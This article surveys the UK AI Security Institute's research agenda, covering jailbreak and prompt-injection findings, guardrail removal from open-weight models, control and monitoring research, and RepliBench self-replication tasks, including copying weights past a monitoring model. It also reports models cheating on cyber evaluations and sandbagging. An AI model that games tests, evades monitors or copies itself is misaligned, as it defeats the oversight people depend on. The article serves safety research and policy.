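# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda and its picture of frontier AI risk

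## What the institute is and how it chose its priorities

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that researches the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. It works on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's newest GPT models and Anthropic's newest Claude models. Much of its work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. AISI often runs them before a developer releases the system.

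In May 2025 AISI published an agenda of the risks it studies and the remedies it hopes to build. AISI must choose which dangers to spend its limited money and staff on, so its priorities amount to a view of how advanced AI could go wrong. The agenda is not a forecast and has no timeline.

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to test frontier AI models inside government, and it kept the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity"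 from rapid advances in AI. They said it would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. They argued for a public body on the grounds that AI companies ran most evaluations themselves, that nobody outside could verify the results, and that tests bearing on national security need knowledge only governments hold.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged with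 the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced two substantive changes: the institute would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nonetheless said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

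In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle defended the new name by saying that AISI's staff are scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as bias. He kept the more speculative dangers in scope, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that AISI's researchers wanted to understand how it could happen. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly.

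Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from AISI's remit, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He warned that no one in government might now be responsible for a range of harms, and that this neglect could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf criticised AISI's new closeness to the defence establishment. She feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would clear AI systems for military use too early, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Bhatti, who favours faster adoption,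 complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that AISI still concentrated on a narrow set of risks when it could have been spreading good practice in using AI.

The government replied ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means independent checks of AI systems.

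The word "always" is hard to accept, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper of 2023 listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, an article for Fortune, noted that the institute had also invited grant applications on such topics. So the remit did shrink. Kyle's reply named two other programmes but described neither as testing frontier models for bias, which the 2023 plan had promised. But Meyer overstated the change in reporting that AISI had stopped watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". The agenda published less than three months later has programmes on both.

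### The agenda and its tests

The government released the agenda on 6 May 2025, according to *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* divides the work into eleven programmes: six on particular risks, two on measurement and three on solutions.

| Group | Programme | Subject |
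|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyber Misuse | AI help with attacks on computer systems |
| | Dual-use Science | Scientific skill in AI that people could turn to harm |
| | Criminal Misuse | AI help with crime more broadly |
| | Autonomous Systems | AI that acts harmfully without real human oversight |
| | Societal Resilience | Effects of wide AI use on the economy and institutions |
| | Human Influence | Manipulation, persuasion and deception of people by AI |
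| Measurement | Science of Evaluations | Making tests accurate and robust |
| | Capabilities Post-Training | Bringing out the most a model can do in a test |
| Solutions | Safeguard Analysis | Technical barriers to misusing or attacking AI systems |
| | Control | Monitoring and restrictions for AI that might work against its developers |
| | Alignment | Ways to keep AI from attempting harm at all |

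The institute weighs three considerations when choosing which risks to prioritise. A risk should be able to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. The most advanced AI capabilities should make it markedly worse. And a government-backed research organisation should be best placed to deliver the remedies.

None of the three criteria measures how probable a harm is. AISI says it will revise the list as it gathers evidence on the severity and prevalence of new risks, but a risk can qualify on severity alone. This helps explain why the list includes loss of human control alongside fraud and hacking, even though the government in 2023 placed loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme" risks.

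The tests also give a better reason for leaving out bias than the ones Kyle gave. Bias does poorly on the second test because ordinary software can also discriminate, and on the third because university researchers or existing regulators can study it without access to secrets. Birtwistle could fairly answer that it passes the first, since he pointed to harms that had already happened in scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

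The published agenda describes only part of AISI's programme. AISI withholds the full scope of its methods and objectives, citing their sensitivity, and presents each list of future projects as a sample. The agenda gives only a one-sentence definition of Dual-use Science. This is a large omission, because Kyle named chemical and biological weapons first each time he listed the institute's concerns in February 2025. The space a subject gets in the agenda is therefore a poor guide to how much AISI worries about it. AISI withholds more about its methods than its findings. In *Our 2025 year in review*, written when he was AISI's director, Beaumont (2025) reported rapid growth in AI's biological and chemical capabilities, drawing on a public report of the institute's test results.

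No newer agenda appears to have replaced this one. AISI described it as a snapshot that would change with the technology, but in mid-2026 its website still linked to it as "our most recent research agenda".

### Three routes to impact

A research body with no regulatory powers needs some other way to affect what happens, and AISI names three.

It calls the first "state awareness", which means giving decision-makers an accurate picture of frontier AI so that they can target policy well. The intended audience is the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners, followed by other countries. In 2025, according to Beaumont, this work included briefings and several exercises in which officials practised planning for new AI capabilities and coordinating in a crisis.

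Through its work on international protocols, AISI tries to turn research findings into shared standards and to get developers and other governments to follow them. It helped launch a network of similar institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. They also report that several of these bodies, and independent evaluators in the US, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Using the same tool may do as much to make their methods consistent as a formal standard would.

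The remaining route is to act as an "independent technical partner" to the companies by testing their models, telling them about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and suggesting fixes. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models. Its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's refusals across many different requests. These figures come from Beaumont's review of his own institute, and he did not say how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed. He credits the rigour of the tests for the developers' continued cooperation.

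The first two routes depend heavily on this one. Without it, AISI could still buy access to released models and download open ones, as anyone can. But it would lose the weeks before a model's public release in which it can warn ministers or have a safeguard repaired. It would also lose the unusual forms of access that companies grant to a partner, such as early versions of Anthropic's filters against misuse, which AISI attacked to find their weaknesses.

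### Access without legal power

Companies give AISI this early access voluntarily, as it has no legal power to make them hand over a model. In September 2026 the arrangement failed for a time. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

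Anthropic had by then withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, and AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the next models at issue were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the interval between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably lost access for longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 earlier. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, American developers may now share models with AISI without displeasing the administration, but they are not obliged to. The episode showed that the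 US government, which AISI's agenda names as a principal audience for its findings, could close the third route with a request.

While the institute still had its old name, the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and a "statutory footing" for AISI, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* notes. But when asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025), in the ministerial answer *AI Security Institute*, did not commit either way and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, repeated that position to the House of Lords in October.

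People who want legislation disagree about what AISI should become under it. ControlAI, a campaign group, would make it an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends independence from government without regulatory powers, because companies and other governments trust AISI as a technical body and might stop doing so if it could punish them. The right choice depends on how much the voluntary system achieves. Enforcement puts valuable cooperation at risk if companies take part because the testing is useful to them, but there is less to lose if they take part only while it is no burden. The events of September 2026 are some evidence for the second possibility, though the pressure then came from a government and not from the companies' own interests.

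Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They propose that it support a British industry of independent AI testers, help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and lead research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. They concede that supporting a testing industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate.

After the dispute, the government moved towards legal powers and then, it seems, away from them. In October 2026 it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps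 in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Less than three weeks later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview, reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their technology if it legislated alone. His position does not strictly contradict the October amendment, since a power to test when ministers see cause is weaker than a requirement to test every frontier model. Reynolds also has a point about the reach of British law.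 If a British access law had been in force in September, OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in the United States, would have faced a legal demand from London and a contrary request from the White House.

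## Misuse of AI and its effects on society

Five of the agenda's six risk programmes deal with the misuse of AI or the effects of its widespread use on society. AISI withholds the details of its work on dual-use science, so outsiders can examine only the other four, which cover cyber misuse, criminal misuse, human influence and societal resilience.

The work on misuse depends on uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the internet alone. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock provides almost no uplift if a web search turns up the same instructions. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group an AI model and a similar group only the internet, then comparing how well the two do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes one such study, in which non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for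 recovering a virus.

### Cyber misuse

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) feared "an exponential increase in the rate and sophistication of cyberattacks", including attacks on critical national infrastructure and profitable cybercrime on a larger scale. To design its tests, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending computer systems, to pick a scenario that could do serious damage. It then works out what abilities an AI model would need for the scenario to happen, and how much expertise an attacker would need to draw those abilities out of the model. Finally, it writes tasks that test for them. For example, if the scenario is a criminal gang shutting down a water company, someone has to learn which of the company's machines face the internet, find a flaw in one and write software to exploit it, and AISI has tests for all of these skills.

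By May 2025, AISI had more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which require roughly professional-level skill. It can run them quickly before a model's release, but they often fail to show the full extent of a model's abilities. AISI therefore also uses "expert probing", in which specialists in cyber security and AI work with a model by hand to find the limit of its abilities and how little human help it needs to finish a task.

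In the agenda, the institute promised two further kinds of test. One would compare novices who have AI models with novices who have only the internet. The other would use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks using software tools) must complete each step of an attack in turn.

Models have improved very quickly on cyber ranges. In December 2025 AISI reported that they still struggled with a nine-stage range. They were increasingly able to pass the easiest of the first three stages but seldom passed the other two. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, and announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*,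 2026).

Zero Energy is an AISI cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no flaw for the models to find. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's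 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A badly configured router also let the models impersonate machines inside the network, so they began with more access than AISI intended. But AISI expects that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

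### The forecast and the attacks of 2026

The NCSC, which monitors cyber incidents outside the laboratory, changed its assessment in the autumn of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported that a "marked rise" had been under way since September.

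Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences and connect it to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. The resulting agent works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it costs little to run. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

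The agenda's forecast was therefore about half right by the end of November. Attacks had become more frequent but not more sophisticated, and the NCSC published no count that would show whether the rise was exponential. Zero Energy suggests that sophistication could also rise, since the two OpenAI models devised new techniques. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called the result a significant step up. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as saying that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, and that open models will probably have similar skill during 2027. The NCSC also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency forecasts that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical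 infrastructure within two years.

The NCSC's account also shows a gap in AISI's plan to measure uplift by studying novices. Such a study would show whether AI lets unskilled people do things they otherwise could not. It would not measure how much more an experienced criminal can do with AI, such as attacking a hundred companies in the time it once took to attack ten. The attacks of 2026 look more like the work of experienced criminals operating at greater scale than of novices with new abilities.

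AISI listed work on the balance between attackers and defenders among its future projects. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has provisionally concluded that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences.

### Criminal misuse

The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2025 that it did not know which kinds of crime AI would increase most. It began with the simpler question of whether models agree to help criminals.

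AISI worked with government partners to write a set of questions requesting technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Some of the questions are openly criminal, while others could have an innocent purpose. AISI rewords and repeats them to make a large dataset, then puts them to a range of models. It uses another language model to grade each answer as "Substantial", "Unsubstantial" or "Refusal".

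Suppose a model answers the embezzlement question with a page about invented suppliers and invoices that fall just below the limit for a manager's approval, and the grader marks it "Substantial". Many such grades mean that the developer has trained the model poorly to refuse, but they do not establish uplift. Textbooks for auditors describe the same schemes, the advice may be wrong for the company in question, and the thief still needs a job with access to payments. A refusal can also mislead, because the same model might answer five innocent-looking questions about accounting software that together provide the same help. AISI acknowledged that the test used only single text questions and measured only compliance.

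For the institute's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with police and policy experts to test models over long conversations about romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. They found that current models gave minimal practical help with complex crime, but models with public weights gave substantially more after being retrained to remove their guardrails. Splitting a criminal request into harmless-looking pieces worked better than asking openly or using a jailbreak.

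The researchers concluded that text-generating models posed relatively little risk for now. This is compatible with AISI's statement in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* that criminal misuse "is already here", because a model can save a fraudster time on parts of a scam even if it is little use for planning the whole. The more serious limitation is that the tests covered only text. AISI itself had noted in *Navigating the uncharted* that criminals were using AI that handles sound and images to make fraud more convincing, and the test results may not apply to a romance scam that uses a cloned voice. Evidence from real cases is also hard to get. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that fraudsters hide what they do and that reports often fail to name the model they used.

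### Safeguards and open-weight models

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run a second model that checks conversations for harmful content, and sometimes ban users who keep making such requests. AISI's Safeguard Analysis team tests these defences by attacking them and measures, among other things, how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

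AISI had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, but some systems had become much harder to break. For questions about biological weapons and similar misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Safeguards improved more slowly in other areas. In a separate comparison, jailbreaking one model took five hours for biology but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Developers have put more effort into biology, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. Hacking is harder to block because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

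In a public attack competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so more capable models were not much safer. The hours of expert work needed to jailbreak a model may be an unreliable measure of its safety, because in February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

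AI agents increase the risk from misuse because they can carry out harmful tasks that a chatbot would only describe. AgentHarm, a benchmark that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, tests whether agents refuse such tasks. AISI reported that leading models were "surprisingly compliant" even without a jailbreak, and that simple jailbreak templates could easily be adapted to agents. The jailbroken agents also kept their skills and could still complete harmful multi-step tasks. This matters because a jailbreak that left the model confused would be of little use to a criminal. The findings describe the models of that time, but AISI continued to use the benchmark, with some tasks kept secret, to test new models before release.

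The safeguards programme also covers attacks on an agent's owner. An outsider can trick the agent into leaking private data by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it will read.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone can download one and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and whoever runs it can leave out any second model that checks for harm. If a weakness is found later, the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. AISI needed about 20 minutes to jailbreak an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

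A more promising defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well and selectively for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. This is a serious problem for AISI because its influence depends on working with developers. It can persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to repair a safeguard, but the attackers the NCSC described can use models that no longer run any company's safeguards.

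AISI argues that even imperfect safeguards are useful because, if the best models are well defended when a dangerous ability first appears, defenders have time to prepare before cheap models catch up. That time depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones, a gap AISI estimates in months.

### Human influence

AISI is concerned that AI may change what people think and do when they rely on it for advice and company. The agenda divides this into three risks. An AI system might openly persuade or deceive someone. People might form one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot and become easy to manipulate. Or a system might steer its users' opinions and habits without their noticing, for a company's profit or a political cause. AISI studies all three mainly through experiments with volunteers. In one, a volunteer chats with a human or an AI and tries to work out their chat partner's gender,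 without knowing whether the partner has been told to lie.

The largest body of evidence concerns open persuasion. In experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI recorded people's views on political issues before and after a conversation with a model, and compared the change with that in a control group. Larger models were more persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models identical training in conversation. They then trained two models specifically to persuade, by having them send whichever reply a separate model predicted would be most convincing. This moved opinion by a further two to three percentage points, or by more than three when the models were also trained on examples of persuasive dialogue. Training models to persuade mattered more than their size, so a small open model could rival a large commercial one. The most effective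 instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made the models' claims less accurate.

AISI has also checked whether ordinary chatbot use misleads voters. In its survey of nearly 2,500 people, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In controlled trials, chatbots and web searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. This is compatible with the persuasion results, because a chatbot asked for information behaves differently from one instructed to win an argument. The danger therefore depends largely on who controls the instructions.

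Emotional bonds are harder to study by experiment. AISI surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 people in the UK and found that a third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and that 4% did so daily. Most of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT. AISI also followed a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During an outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many users described anxiety, lost sleep or other signs of withdrawal. Members of such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most people, so the posts show that dependence exists but not how common it is. AISI gave no comparable figures for imperceptible influence in its trends report.

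### Societal resilience

Societal resilience was a new programme in 2025. The AI Security Institute listed six large-scale risks for it to follow:

- people relying too heavily on AI
- AI agents interacting in ways that destabilise markets or communications
- unreliable AI output that damages health or security
- changes in the job market that threaten the economy
- weaknesses in critical infrastructure that has AI built into it
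- AI-generated content spreading on a mass scale

Testing a model before its release can reveal little about most of these risks. For example, trading agents could set off a market crash by reacting to one another, and testing each agent alone might not reveal the fault. A model that sometimes gives wrong answers may be harmless in a classroom but dangerous in a power station's control room. AISI therefore wants to use data collection, interviews and observation to track who uses AI and for what, including uses that employers have not approved. In July 2025 its new team set out four priorities in *Navigating the uncharted*: overreliance in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in the financial system.

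Developers publish connectors that let AI agents use outside tools, and AISI sorted more than 1,000 finance-related ones by how much freedom they give an agent. At the bottom of its five-level scale, an agent can only read data such as share prices, and near the top it can transfer money or cryptocurrency. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents act on their own, with the sharpest rise in the final month. This is an early warning, but the listings don't show how often anyone uses these tools or how much money passes through them.

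In 2026 AISI extended the approach to 177,000 agent tools to learn what tasks agents perform. It also ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. The pilot provides only indirect evidence about job losses, since employers can use higher productivity either to produce more or to employ fewer people. The companies that run the models probably have better evidence on all six risks in their usage records, but AISI can see those records only if the companies agree.

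## Growing capabilities and the loss of human control

The agenda's remaining risk programme, Autonomous Systems, deals with AI that causes harm without meaningful human oversight. The size of that risk depends on how capable AI becomes. AISI gives no date or probability for any level of capability, but its research plans make sense only under certain assumptions about progress.

### The assumptions behind the agenda

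In May 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted its control programme to stay effective as AI progresses "towards AGI or ASI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds them. The alignment programme addresses later systems that have already passed AGI. AISI evidently thinks such systems are likely enough to prepare for, though this doesn't mean it expects them soon.

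AISI wrote that developers were taking only minimal precautions against a model that might work against them. Those precautions were arguably enough for the models of 2025, but AISI did not expect them to hold against systems far better at getting round them. In a March 2025 post, *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI had already warned that this gap "is growing fast". It gave no measurement of the gap, which would be hard to quantify because capabilities and protections have no common unit. The growth of capabilities is easier to measure, and two of the agenda's programmes exist to do so.

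### Measuring what a model can do

The first of these programmes works on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts or further training to get a model's best performance in a test. A model that fails a hacking task when it can only write text may pass once it can run its own code and read the error messages. If AISI tests models only without such help, it will tell ministers that a danger is further off than it is.

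AISI's researchers try different instructions, build specialised tools, compare ways of organising an agent and retrain some models. In May 2025 their agent had the best score on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that, in late 2024, the best software for turning a model into an agent raised the average success rate on a public set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with a very simple version. AISI has limited time with a model before release, and it admits that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

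The science of evaluations programme checks whether evaluation scores are reliable. The AI Security Institute described the field as young, with no agreed methods, immature tools and haphazard data analysis. Long tests are also expensive, so researchers have few results to work with. If a model succeeds in six runs out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%, and another model that succeeds in eight may be no better.

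AISI uses a statistical technique called hierarchical Bayesian modelling. It estimates the models' skills and the tasks' difficulty together, so that results on one task inform the estimates for similar ones. If a model has done well on nine tasks that involve finding flaws in websites, a single failure on a tenth counts for less than it would on its own. The method gives firmer conclusions from the same data, provided the tasks depend on the same skill.

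AISI also wants to predict a new model's scores before testing it, using facts about the model and earlier models' results. Good predictions would give ministers more warning. They would also help catch bad tests, because a score far below the prediction might mean that the researchers had failed to bring out the model's abilities. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

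### How fast capabilities have grown

AISI's later measurements support the assumption of rapid progress, at least in computing. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a human expert more than an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish without help rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months.

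AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, and it has timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend implied, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. In November the institute said that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still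 (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026).

The estimates have two weaknesses. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer show where those models would fail. AISI also fitted the trend to a small number of models, although the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of those released before Mythos Preview is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI on a broader range of software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the speed is unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's tasks.

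The result also depends on how much computing power AISI lets a model use. When AISI estimated its doubling times, it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, raised the cap to 50 million, and the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

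A low token cap distorts the results because it cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and can use billions on a week's work, so it may fail a long task only because it ran out of tokens. The 14-hour figure still calls for some caution. In May the longest task in AISI's cyber suite took an expert 12 hours, so the researchers had probably extrapolated beyond anything they had tested.

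Open-weight models have followed close behind closed ones. To measure the lag, AISI finds an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and compares their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open model tested, was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack.

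A shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability. When the doubling time was eight months, a lag of eight months gave the best closed models a time horizon about twice as long as that of the best open ones. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of five and a half months makes it slightly more than twice as long. The shorter lag still gives defenders less time to prepare before a given ability becomes available to everyone.

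All this fits the agenda's view that capabilities would keep growing quickly, but it does not show that AGI is near. AISI says its trends cannot predict when AI will reach any particular threshold. The trends also come mainly from tasks where an agent can check its own progress by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, extra computing power soon stopped helping.

### From capability to loss of control

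Loss of control is a situation where AI systems act harmfully and people cannot oversee, correct or stop them. No such disaster has happened, so AISI has no past cases to study and borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers also have to prevent accidents that are too rare and too severe to learn about through experience.

One of these methods is fault tree analysis. An engineer starts with the accident, such as an overheated reactor, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Perhaps the main pump and the backup pump must both fail, and the backup can fail only if someone has left a valve shut. In the other method, system-theoretic process analysis, the engineer looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. The engineer maps who instructs whom and what information comes back, then asks which instructions would be dangerous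 if they came at the wrong time or not at all. For instance, a manager at an AI company might approve an agent's work based on the agent's own summary, and so be unable to see what needs correcting even though nothing has broken.

This analysis gives AISI a list of abilities a model would need to escape human control. Most are too broad to test directly, so AISI divides each into smaller skills and draws a diagram showing which skills depend on others. It can then test the skills one at a time, often on imitation websites and networks, and see which are improving before any model has the full set.

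RepliBench, a benchmark AISI published in 2025, applies this approach to self-replication. To spread across the internet on its own, a model would have to obtain a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find computers to run them on, start the copy and keep it running. AISI described 50 tasks that cover such skills. In one, a model has to copy out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

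AISI reports that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The 2025 figure is not the chance that a model could replicate itself, because AISI simplified the tasks and a model would have to complete every step in the chain. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. However, a real agent could retry failed steps, and models have improved since.

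### What models can do and what they tend to do

RepliBench measures capability, or what a model can do when asked, but loss of control also depends on propensity, or what a model tends to do unprompted. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself. Models could sometimes deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging), but AISI had seen this only when it told them to.

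The AI Security Institute planned to study whether models tend to preserve themselves, undermine human controls or attempt catastrophic harm. It also planned to study whether they pursue resources such as money or access because these are useful for almost any goal. The institute separately researches ways to limit the damage a misaligned system could do.

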